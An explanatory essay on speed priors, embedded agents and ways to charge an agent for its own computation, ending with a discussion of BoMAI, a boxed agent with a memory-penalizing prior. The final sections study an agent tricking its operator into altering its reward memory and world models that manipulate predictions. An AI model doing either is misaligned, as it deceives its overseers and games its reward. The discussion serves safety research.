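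An agent with a perfect oracle of this kind gains nothing from thinking further about how others will predict it. The paper suggests that an imperfect predictor, such as a neural network, could benefit from reasoning through a few levels of "I predict that you predict". This reasoning adds computation but no new information. The paper also lists as a limitation that all the agents must share the same oracle, which amounts to working out in advance how their predictions fit together.

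Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem of embedded world models informally and don't propose a weighting that includes time.

| Approach | Is the true world among the hypotheses? | Does running time affect the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable agent that uses $S_{\text{Fast}}$, in a computable world | yes, but its weight goes to zero | yes |
| Joint version of AIXI in Wyeth and Hutter | not in general | no |
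| Reflective oracles in Leike and colleagues | yes | no |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | yes | no, although each program must limit its queries |

One could try to combine the approaches by giving oracle programs a speed penalty that counts each query as one step. An agent that chooses its action with a single query would then add only a few steps per turn to the time needed to generate its world. The contradiction with $p^*$ would disappear, because the agent could learn what $p^*$ predicts without running it. But the penalty would not count the computation behind the oracle's answers. If we replaced the oracle with the algorithm of Leike and colleagues, that computation would take place in the world again, and $p^*$ would have to simulate every step of it.

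## What the inhabitants of a quickly computed universe should expect

If Schmidhuber is right that our universe was drawn from the speed prior, its inhabitants can use the prior to work out which universe they are probably in, how long it will last and which machines they can expect to build. If the inhabitants compute, their own thinking adds steps to the universe's program, which affects the answers.

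### Which universe an observer is in

FAST may run many universes that contain the same observer. Some copies would have identical experiences for a while, in universes that begin alike and later diverge. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the observer is in a particular one of these universes is proportional to that universe's prior probability. Schmidhuber's formula depends only on whether a universe contains the observer, so a thousand copies give a universe no more weight than a single copy would.

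He concludes that the fastest way of computing an observer essentially determines the observer's most likely instances. If two universe programs have the same length, and one reaches the observer's present moment after $10^{12}$ steps and the other after $10^{15}$, the observer is a thousand times more likely to be in the first universe. If the second program were 10 bits shorter, the two would be about equally likely under $S_{Kt}$.

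The number of steps needed to compute a universe includes the observer's own thinking, because a universe contains a thinking observer only if its program computes the thoughts. Every program for a universe with this observer therefore has to do that computation, which makes the differences between the programs matter less.

Suppose two programs of equal length spend $10^6$ and $10^9$ steps on the observer's surroundings. If the observer's thinking adds 1,000 steps to each, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the surroundings that take fewer steps. If it adds $10^{12}$ steps, the totals differ by only 0.1 percent and the odds are almost even. By this illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, observers who think a great deal have little reason to expect the rest of their universe to be quick to compute.

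The prior also favors futures in which the laws of nature stay the same. Schmidhuber (2013), in *In the beginning was the code*, argues that they probably will, because futures in which the rules suddenly change are harder to compute. A program that changes its rules at the trillionth step usually needs about 40 extra bits to specify that step, which lowers its weight by a factor of about a trillion. The Solomonoff prior $M$ penalizes such a program in the same way.

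In the same talk he argues that a program for a universe like ours but without you would probably be much longer and slower than the original. The extra length is plausible, since the program needs code to find and remove one person. But it could run faster than the original, because it would no longer have to compute that person's thoughts.

### How long the universe will last

Under the speed prior, infinite futures have probability zero. Schmidhuber calculates that the history of our universe has at most a 50 percent chance of continuing into the next phase of FAST, which takes about twice as long as the current one. If each moment of history takes about the same number of steps to compute, the chance that the universe reaches $2^n$ times its present age is at most $2^{-n}$. It is about 14 billion years old, so it has at most about one chance in a thousand of reaching 14 trillion years.

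He makes an exception for a universe whose early states are much harder to compute than its later ones. Suppose a program needs $10^{12}$ steps to set up the world and then 1,000 steps per observation. Its total running time grows by only one part in a million between the 1,000th and the 2,000th observation, so the universe is almost certain to double its age. If the computation needed per moment grows, as it might in an expanding universe, the chance of survival is lower than the bound. For instance, if the total running time grows with the square of the age, the chance of doubling the age is one in four.

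We can apply the same reasoning to a single period of thought. Suppose that one program $p$ has nearly all the weight, has run for $t_0$ steps, and needs $d$ more to print the next observation, mostly because it has to simulate an agent's thinking. Under the definition of $S_{Kt}$ by Filan and colleagues, the probability that this observation arrives is

$$\frac{2^{-|p|}/(t_0+d)}{2^{-|p|}/t_0}=\frac{t_0}{t_0+d}.$$

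This calculation follows directly from the definition, but it isn't in the published work. The program's length cancels out, so $S_{\text{Fast}}$ gives the same result.

| Steps so far, $t_0$ | Steps to the next observation, $d$ | Chance that it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $10^9$ | $10^6$ | 0.999 |
| $10^9$ | $10^9$ | 0.5 |
| $10^6$ | $10^9$ | 0.001 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^9$ | 0.999 |

An agent's chance of surviving a thought depends on how long the thought is compared with the whole history before it. Splitting a long thought into shorter ones doesn't improve that chance. A thousand thoughts of a million steps each, starting from $t_0=10^9$, double the total running time, so the chance of surviving all of them is one half.

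For humans the effect is negligible. If every moment takes the same number of steps to compute, an hour of hard thought adds as much running time as an hour of sleep. In a universe 14 billion years old, the chance of the world ending during that hour is about one in $10^{14}$.

### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability of a semimeasure as an agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They define death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. They study AIXI and related agents, not agents that use the speed prior.

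An agent that maximizes reward provably treats this kind of death like a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, zero is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, the same agent seeks certain death. This is unusual, because subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does.

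With a speed prior, slow computations are dangerous in that they reduce the weight given to the rewards that follow. Suppose AIS is taking its last turn and its environment program has run for $10^9$ steps. Two actions both earn a reward of 0.8, but the environment needs $10^6$ further steps to respond to the first and $10^9$ to respond to the second. Their expected rewards are $0.8\times0.999\approx0.8$ and $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, so AIS chooses the quick action. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, the expected rewards become about −0.2 and −0.1, and AIS chooses the slow action. An embedded agent that used an unnormalized speed prior would have a similar reason to avoid or prolong its own thinking.

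The two priors also differ in what an agent can learn from surviving. In AIXI, the risk of death is part of particular hypotheses. Each time the agent survives a risk, it shifts its belief from the risky environment to a version without the risk. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it takes goes to zero, even if the true risk does not. AIXI may still believe that some action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

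Under a speed prior, every hypothesis loses weight as it runs, so none assures the agent that the world will continue. If each observation takes equally long to compute, the chance that the world ends before the next one falls to $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ observations. These chances fall so slowly that the world is still certain to end eventually. If an embedded agent thinks each turn for as long as the whole history has taken so far, its chance of surviving is one half every turn.

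Solomonoff normalization removes the risk because it divides the missing probability among the possible next symbols. If only one program remains, the next observation becomes certain however long the agent thinks. In the example with AIS, both actions are then worth 0.8.

The agent's thinking still affects the relative weights of hypotheses if some take more computation to simulate it than others. Suppose two equally long programs have each run for $10^9$ steps and predict different next bits. One needs $10^9$ more steps to simulate the agent's deliberation, while the other has a shortcut that takes $10^6$. After normalization, the program with the shortcut has about two thirds of the weight, compared with half if neither program had a shortcut.

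Normalization also contradicts the postulate behind the speed prior. Every million-bit string takes at least a million steps to print, so by the postulate these strings together should get no more than about a millionth of the probability, but the normalized prior gives them all of it. Someone who wants only to predict the next observation, assuming that there is one, can normalize. But the prediction that the universe will end depends on not redistributing the missing probability.

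### Random decay and quantum computers

Schmidhuber also predicts that apparent randomness in nature comes from a fast pseudorandom generator. The decay times of widely separated neutrons would then follow a common pattern, which he thinks physicists should look for. Finding the pattern would confirm the prediction, but he concedes that failing to find it within a fixed time wouldn't necessarily refute it. If the generator were cryptographically secure, no practical search would succeed.

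He also predicts that algorithms relying on random inputs from nature will not scale well. This doesn't follow if the generator is secure, because an efficient algorithm that did noticeably worse with the generator's output than with true randomness could be used to tell the two apart.

A third prediction concerns quantum computers, and experiments provide more evidence about it. *The New AI* predicts that large-scale quantum computation will not work well because it would use too many computational resources. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the joint state of $n$ qubits generally takes $2^n$ numbers. An ordinary program that simulates the machine directly has to update all these numbers for each operation. If our universe runs on a classical computer, a large quantum computer could therefore greatly delay the next observation.

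Consider two programs for our universe. Program Q computes quantum mechanics exactly. Program C uses an approximation that takes less computation and has matched every observation so far, but breaks down in large quantum computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both have run for $2^{400}$ steps (about $10^{120}$) and that C is 100 bits longer. Q's weight under $S_{Kt}$ is then 100 bits higher. When someone switches on a 1,000-qubit computer, Q needs about $2^{1000}$ more steps, which reduces its weight by 600 bits. C's weight is now 500 bits higher, so an observer should expect the computer to fail. A 70-qubit computer would hardly change Q's running time, so Q would still have the higher weight.

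Q probably could not have been so fast up to that point. In his December 2025 keynote, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers), the physicist John Preskill recalls Paul Dirac's complaint that the equation for ordinary matter is usually too complicated to solve for more than a few electrons. If Q has to track all the entangled particles in the universe, C would have overtaken it long before anyone built a quantum computer. The prediction therefore depends on whether a program like C exists. Schmidhuber suggests that the universe may run on a discrete process that Schrödinger's equation only approximates, but he doesn't say what that process is.

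In his Serious Science lecture, he limits the prediction to universal machines that could break codes and says that some machines for simulating quantum systems may work well. But his argument seems to apply to those machines too, because simulating a highly entangled system could require as many numbers as running any other quantum program on the same qubits.

### The evidence so far

In the 2012 talk, Schmidhuber said there had been no progress in practical quantum computation for a dozen years and called it "sexy, but dead". That description is out of date. According to Quantum Frontiers, machines in 2025 could run circuits with thousands of two-qubit operations, although a wide variety of applications will require billions or trillions. The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a widely used type of encryption has fallen from 20 million to less than a million. But nobody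 had yet used a quantum computer to factor a number that ordinary computers could not.

Most of the recent progress has been in error correction, which spreads the information in one logical qubit over several physical ones. In November 2025, a Harvard-led team reported a 448-atom system with an error rate below the threshold under which adding qubits reduces errors. The lead author said in the Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) that the design was conceptually scalable, but that many technical challenges remained before machines could have millions of qubits.

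IBM (2026) announced in July that it had run a circuit with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. The run took about 15 minutes, and IBM says that leading classical methods would take infeasibly long. Simulating the circuit classically by updating $2^{70}$ numbers for each gate would take about $3\times10^{24}$ steps. That is far too many to be practical, but insignificant next to the $10^{120}$ steps in the example. Anyone who expected quantum computers to fail at this size was wrong, but an observer who believes in the speed prior needn't have expected them to fail.

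The task was also a form of sampling, in which the computer produces random-looking strings with particular probabilities. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) points out that the output of such tasks often has no features that anyone can check. A universe program could then print pseudorandom bits instead, and its inhabitants wouldn't notice. This objection is weaker for IBM's circuit, which has additional structure that lets it detect errors and put a lower limit on the computation's accuracy.

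In October, Quantinuum (2026) reported about five errors per million operations for a logical qubit on its Helios computer. The error rate fell by a factor of 12 with each increase in code size. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives Google's previous benchmark as 772 per million. These figures are for storing information. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), citing *New Scientist*, gives about seven errors per 100,000 uses for a simple operation between two logical qubits. Quantinuum plans to have a fault-tolerant machine by 2029. The results make it less likely that noise alone will stop quantum computers from getting larger, but they don't test whether computations with very large entangled states work.

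Factoring a large number would be a better test, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Even this might not settle the matter, since the universe's program only has to produce the right observations. Suppose a classical method could factor the number in $2^{112}$ steps. A program that detected what the quantum computer was doing could use this method and print the factors, adding almost nothing to a running time of $2^{400}$ steps. The extra code needed would reduce the program's weight.

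### A classical or a quantum reference machine

The argument against quantum computers assumes that the reference machine $U$ is classical. Wei Dai has asked whether $U$ should be quantum, since the real world is, and what happens if the real world and $U$ differ in what they can compute efficiently.

Schmidhuber says that if our universe comes from running GUESS on some machine, we can estimate its probability using a different machine with no essential difference in the result. This is reasonable for two classical computers that can simulate each other with little slowdown. But no known method lets a classical computer simulate every quantum computer without an exponential slowdown. The Solomonoff prior $M$ doesn't have this problem, because the simulation code has a fixed length and $M$ ignores running time.

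If $U$ is a quantum computer, Q can run the 1,000-qubit machine directly. A billion operations take roughly a billion steps, far fewer than $2^{400}$. Q therefore keeps its 100-bit advantage over C, and the observer should expect the machine to work. Ordinary matter also becomes much faster to compute, so exact quantum mechanics no longer competes with an approximation that is faster to compute.

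A classical $U$ might lead to the same conclusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *John Preskill, laziness enabler* that nobody has ruled out a fast classical algorithm for simulating quantum mechanics. If one exists, large quantum computers wouldn't slow the universe's program down much on either kind of machine.

Unless a fast classical shortcut exists, a working code-breaking quantum computer would therefore be evidence against a speed prior with a classical $U$, but not against one with a quantum $U$. To make a prediction, one has to choose $U$ before seeing the result. Schmidhuber does this by adopting Konrad Zuse's thesis that the universe is a deterministic computation, for example on a cellular automaton. With a quantum $U$, he would have to change the definition of the prior, because a quantum program generally produces different outputs with different probabilities.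 If those outputs were truly random, he would also have to give up his prediction about neutron decay.

The choice of $U$ matters even more for an observer who thinks with a quantum computer. A thought that takes a billion operations on 1,000 qubits adds about a billion steps to the universe's program if $U$ is quantum, but about $2^{1030}$ steps if $U$ is classical and has no shortcut. After $2^{400}$ steps of history, the unnormalized chance that the observer makes another observation is almost 1 with the quantum $U$ and about $2^{-630}$ with the classical one.

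## Where a charge for the agent's own thinking can be placed

A prior is arguably the wrong place to penalize prediction time. A prior assigns a probability to each world, and the time an agent takes to predict a world doesn't change how likely that world is. Prediction time should therefore affect what an agent does, including what it calculates, but not what it believes. If a detective needs a week to check the butler's alibi and a minute to check the gardener's, the difference is not evidence that the butler is innocent.

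### Does thinking about a world make it less likely?

The argument looks sound for a dualistic agent, because no world contains the agent's thinking. An embedded agent seems to be a counterexample, because under an unnormalized speed prior its thinking lowers the chance that another observation arrives.

Suppose an embedded agent considers two worlds, A and B, whose programs are equally long and have each run for $10^9$ steps. The agent spends $10^9$ steps working out what A predicts and 1,000 steps on B. Both worlds contain the same agent with the same observations, so it has the same thoughts in each. Each program therefore has to simulate its thinking about both worlds. Both running times roughly double, which makes the next observation less likely in both worlds but leaves the odds between A and B even. The odds would shift if one program could simulate the agent faster, but by the same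 amount whichever world the agent was thinking about.

Thinking can make a world less likely to continue, but the time the agent spends evaluating one world doesn't count against that world in particular. A charge for prediction time would have to count the time spent evaluating each world against that world.

An agent that has no time to evaluate a world can still give it weight, and doing so changes how the agent bets. Suppose two worlds, A and B, are equally likely, B predicts that the next bit is 1, and the agent has no time to run A. If it sets A's probability to zero, it becomes certain of a 1 and will pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bit is 1. If it keeps A at one half and has no idea what A predicts, it gives a 1 a probability of 75 percent and declines. Both options save the same amount of computation, but the second accounts for the agent's uncertainty about what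 A predicts. If an agent that kept A at one half is then told that A also predicts a 1, it becomes certain of a 1 without any new evidence about which world is real.

Even if ignoring a world were the same as disbelieving it, the speed prior would penalize the wrong worlds. If a program takes $10^{15}$ steps to print the data, but the agent knows a formula that gives the next bit in ten steps, the agent has no reason to ignore that world, yet $S_{Kt}$ lowers its weight by about 50 bits. A secure pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed runs quickly, so $S_{Kt}$ penalizes its running time only lightly, although no practical predictor can find the seed. An agent that wants to save time needs to know how long it would take to evaluate a world, but $t(p,x)$ is the time the program $p$ takes to print $x$.

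### A quick answer and a slow one

Suppose an agent has to answer a question and can use one of two methods. One takes $10^3$ steps and is right 70 percent of the time, and the other takes $10^9$ steps and is right 99 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a billion steps a second, the faster method takes a microsecond and the slower one takes a second.

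With a speed prior over dualistic environments, as in AIS, the slow method is better, 0.99 to 0.70, because the prior doesn't penalize the agent's thinking time.

The result can change if the agent is embedded and uses an unnormalized speed prior. Suppose one program has nearly all the weight and has run for $10^9$ steps. Simulating the slow method takes another $10^9$ steps, so the chance that the reward arrives is one half. The slow method is then worth only $0.5\times0.99=0.495$. The quick method is better if the world's history is shorter than about 2.4 billion steps. In an older world the slow method is better, even if a fire will reach the agent within half a second and the rest of the world's computation is too small to matter. This charge depends on the age of the universe and doesn't measure what else the agent could do with the time.

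### A charge in the utility

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, put the charge in the utility function, which says how much the agent values each outcome. Their decision maker chooses a Turing machine $M$, which receives an input $i$ and produces an action. The expected utility of choosing $M$ is

$$\sum_{s,\,i}\Pr(s,i)\;u\bigl(s,\;i,\;M(s,i),\;C(M,s,i)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $M(s,i)$ is the action and $C$ measures the complexity of the computation. $C$ can stand for running time, memory, the size of the machine or even the difficulty of finding it. The beliefs are in $\Pr$, and the charge for complexity is in $u$.

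In the example, let the utility be the reward minus $c$ for every step. The slow method is better only if

$$0.99-10^9c\;>\;0.70-10^3c,$$

which means that $c$ must be below about $2.9\times10^{-10}$. If a right answer is worth $1,000, the extra accuracy is worth $290, so the agent should pay up to that much for the extra second of computing.

The charge can vary from step to step. In one of the paper's examples, the decision maker is asked whether a number below $2^{40}$ is prime. A right answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and any computation that takes more than $2^{20}$ steps loses 10. If a wrong answer earns nothing, the quick method is worth 7 and the slow one −0.1.

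Uncertainty about computation still belongs in the agent's beliefs. The agent may not know how long $M$ will run or whether its answer will be right, although both are mathematical facts. Halpern and Pass therefore allow "impossible" states, in which the decision maker treats a composite number as prime or is wrong about a machine's running time. An agent can thus assign probability two thirds to $M$ finishing in time. This belief is about how long a computation will take, and it doesn't make a world less probable for being slow to evaluate.

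In another of their examples, which separates the two even more clearly, a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to a decision maker who has time to try $2^{20}$ combinations. The combination is a 40-digit binary number, so the chance of success is $2^{-20}$ and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If the decision maker learns the first 20 digits, there is time to try all $2^{20}$ remaining combinations. The attempt is then worth the full $1,000,000, although the decision maker's beliefs about the secret number haven't changed. Halpern and Pass call this increase the value of computational information.

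A charge for computation can still affect beliefs indirectly, by leading an agent to stop looking at evidence. Consider an agent that guesses a bit by following the majority of signals that are each right 70 percent of the time. It scores 1 for a correct guess and loses 0.02 for each signal it reads. Its accuracy is 78.4 percent with three signals, 83.7 with five and 87.4 with seven. Going from three to five raises its expected score by 0.053 before the additional charge of 0.04, but going from five to seven raises it by only 0.037. An agent that decides in advance how many signals to read therefore stops at five and ignores any later ones. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. The charge affects the agent's final belief by limiting how many signals it reads, but the agent updates on those signals in the ordinary way.

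A charge for running $M$ can leave out the computation needed to find $M$, just as the speed prior does. For any number, there is a machine that immediately prints the correct answer when asked whether that number is prime. If the agent could choose its machine after seeing the number, this one would take almost no computation to run, but the agent would have to solve the problem to know which machine to choose. Halpern and Pass point out that it matters whether the agent chooses before or after it sees the input, and that an agent that chooses afterwards may be unsure which machine is right. They also acknowledge that calculating the probabilities and utilities in the formula takes computation, and suggest letting the machines calculate these too, but don't work out how.

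Dividing the reward by the number of steps can favor random guessing. The quick method earns $7\times10^{-4}$ per step and the slow one about $10^{-9}$, but a one-step coin toss on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5 per step. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) reject this kind of scoring in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it by acting very fast and at random.

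### A cap on the agent's program

One can limit the agent's computation instead of charging for it. A cap of $10^6$ steps rules out any method that needs more, however valuable the answer is. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace both approaches to game theory, where Ariel Rubinstein began the work on charges and Abraham Neyman began the work on limits.

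AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers every agent program of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per turn, and follows the one with the highest justified estimate of its future reward. The limit of $t$ steps applies to each program separately, while AIXItl itself takes on the order of $t\cdot2^l$ steps per turn. For $t=10^6$ and $l=30$, each turn would take about 12 days at a billion steps a second.

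Before reaching their embedded model, Orseau and Ring consider a similar agent. Each turn, its program has $\tilde t$ steps and $\tilde l$ bits of memory to output an action and the program it will use next turn. If it fails, default values replace them. With $\tilde t=10^6$, the slow method can't finish in one turn, but the agent could write its intermediate results into its next program and continue from there. If the question stayed open, it could finish in about 1,000 turns, plus some overhead. A cap per turn therefore doesn't limit how long an agent can think about one problem, unless something happens in the meantime.

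Someone has to choose the cap in this model, but an embedded agent's cap can follow from the environment that simulates it. *The World Is Bigger!* proves that such an agent's capacity is at most the size of its internal state space, so the agent can't compute anything that requires more memory than the part of the world it occupies.

### The world's clock

If the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, delay puts the agent at a disadvantage even without an explicit penalty for computation. Stuart Russell's 1995 definition of bounded optimality works this way. As Orseau and Ring describe it, the agent's program runs for a fixed slice of real time each turn, for example a hundredth of a second, and resumes where it left off in the next turn. If the program has no action ready, the agent takes a default action.

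With these slices, the slow method needs 100 turns at a billion steps a second, so the agent takes the default action in the first 99. That is harmless in correspondence chess but could be fatal if the agent is driving a car.

If the question closes after $D$ steps, neither method helps when $D$ is below $10^3$. The quick method is better from $10^3$ up to $10^9$, and the slow method is better from $10^9$ on. If the agent doesn't know the deadline, it should choose the slow method only if the question has more than about a 71 percent chance of still being open after $10^9$ steps. The probability that the question is still open does belong in the prior, because it concerns how the world behaves.

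Schaul and colleagues show how to add such a clock to a dualistic model. They want to measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance across many games, and they prefer to let each game continue while the agent thinks. Until the agent decides, it is treated as playing "pass", so the environment receives the delay as a series of actions. In AIS, an environment program would have to compute everything that happens during those passes, so its generation time would include that computation but still not the agent's thinking.

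Their measure gives both kinds of computation a place. It weights each environment μ by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where

$$K(\mu)=l(\mu)+\log\tau(\mu).$$

Here $l(\mu)$ is the length of the environment's description and $\tau(\mu)$ is the expected time to compute one episode. The measure trades description length against computation time, as $S_{Kt}$ does. The agent's own computation time instead affects its score, through a fixed total budget. Schmidhuber developed this measure with two other researchers, so he has himself treated the two computation times separately.

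An agent's actions can make its environment slower to compute, so the separation isn't quite complete. Schaul and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps into a liquid in a physical simulation. They calculate $\tau(\mu)$ for an agent that acts at random, so that an environment's weight doesn't depend on which agent takes the test. They argue that the agent's actions matter less as environments become more complex.

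In Orseau and Ring's final model, the environment runs the agent itself. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's complete state at time $t$, including its program and memory. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],$$

where ρ gives the probability that the environment produces the state $\pi_t$ next, $u$ is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ says how much time $t$ counts. The best agent is the initial program of at most $\tilde l$ bits with the highest value. Orseau and Ring drop the time limit $\tilde t$, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. The length limit applies only to the initial program, and corresponds to the number of bits its programmers are willing to write.

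One example is an agent in the Game of Life that has to keep a pattern of cells, its "heart", intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so one that starts 100 cells away arrives after 400. An agent that needs 500 ticks to find the perfect escape does worse than one that finds an adequate escape in 300. The formula contains no charge for those 500 ticks, but the utility falls because the glider destroys the heart before the agent can escape.

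The formula also leaves out the search for the best initial program. It compares all programs of up to $\tilde l$ bits, but no part of the world carries out that comparison. Orseau and Ring thus avoid the problem of an agent that has to predict its own calculations. They assign a value to every possible agent from outside, and the best one may or may not reason about itself.

Using the model also requires knowing ρ. An agent that doesn't know how fast gliders move, for example, can't tell how long it has to think. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework has no equations for working out ρ from observations, and concludes that it can't be the basis for a solution to the problem of embedded agents. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we know far too little about ρ.

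The table compares the two methods under each approach. The deadlines assume that an answer after the question has closed earns nothing.

| Where the charge is | Quick method | Slow method | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge: AIS with a dualistic environment | 0.70 | 0.99 | slow |
| Unnormalized speed prior, embedded agent, history of $10^9$ steps | 0.70 | 0.495 | quick |
| Utility, $10^{-10}$ per step | 0.70 | 0.89 | slow |
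| Utility, $10^{-9}$ per step | 0.70 | −0.01 | quick |
| Cap of $10^6$ steps | 0.70 | not allowed | quick |
| Clock, deadline after $10^6$ steps | 0.70 | 0 | quick |
| Clock, deadline after $10^{10}$ steps | 0.70 | 0.99 | slow |

### A prior that charges for memory

A penalty in a prior can also serve a purpose unrelated to how likely worlds are or how long an agent thinks. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types its observations and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends first, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining turns. The agent tries to maximize only its reward for the current episode, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside.

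Suppose one world model predicts the reward that the operator types in, and another predicts the reward stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both fit the data equally well. An agent that believes the second model might try to trick the operator into having the memory changed after leaving the room. Since the data can't distinguish the two models, the prior has to favor the first.

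Cohen and colleagues use world models with two phases. During an episode, a model must compute observations and rewards on a work tape of only $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it has an unlimited tape but can't produce any output. A model's weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$ for some β between 0 and 1. If a model treats the outside world as frozen during the episode, it can simulate that world afterwards on the unlimited tape. But if the outside world affects the current reward, the model has to simulate it on the short tape, which takes more cells.

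Suppose the first kind of model needs 1,000 cells and the second needs 1,050. With β = 1/2, the second loses 50 bits relative to the first. If it has an 80-bit advantage for other reasons, such as a shorter description, it is still ahead. With β = 1/4, it loses 100 bits and falls behind.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) use a prior that penalizes the memory a world model uses between reading the episode's actions and printing its rewards. They count the machine's internal states as part of this memory, because a machine with twice as many states can store one more bit. They place the prior in the same line of work as the speed priors of Schmidhuber and of Filan and colleagues, but say that their safety result requires a limit on memory instead of time. The penalty doesn't reduce the computation that their agent,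 BoMAI, needs, and they describe BoMAI as "not remotely tractable". The world models receive the agent's actions on an input tape, so the prior gives the agent no reason to prefer a quick method of choosing them over a slow one.

Under the safety theorem, the agent eventually settles on models in which it can't gain from influencing the outside world, with probability approaching 1 as β approaches zero. This result depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning used more memory in larger environments. They call this a proof of concept.

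Wei Dai, whom the 2021 paper thanks for feedback, raised several objections in an online discussion of a version that penalized computation time. One concerns world models that contain intelligent agents. A short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants predict our data correctly for a while, then change their predictions to influence us. A time penalty might rule this out, because simulating the evolution of life would be slow. Dai replied that the program could instead contain an artificial intelligence written directly, which would be much faster. This intelligence could keep looking for better prediction methods of any length, whereas a speed prior still favors short ones. Cohen answered that a general-purpose intelligence should be slower than a program that contains only the prediction method it would end up using.

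Dai also doubted that anyone could find a suitable β. If it is too small, the best model just prints random bits and the agent is useless, but too large a value may make the agent dangerous, so nobody can safely find the limit by trial and error. Cohen proposed setting β at a safe value and, once there is enough data for human-level performance, excluding world models that use fewer than a minimum number of computation steps per episode. The minimum would rise with each episode until the agent reaches human level.

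Another objection was that the penalty stays fixed as the number of episodes grows, while the advantage of a more accurate model increases. This is also true of the published version. If a more accurate model uses 100 extra cells and gains one bit per episode on its rival, it overtakes the rival after 200 episodes with β = 1/4, and after 2,000 with β = $2^{-20}$. A small β therefore delays the more accurate model but doesn't exclude it. Cohen answered that the penalty is only needed to choose between equally accurate models, and that a single β works for all of them. The theorem supports him if its assumption about memory is true, but it doesn't establish how small β has to be, or how many episodes an agent with that β would need to learn anything useful.
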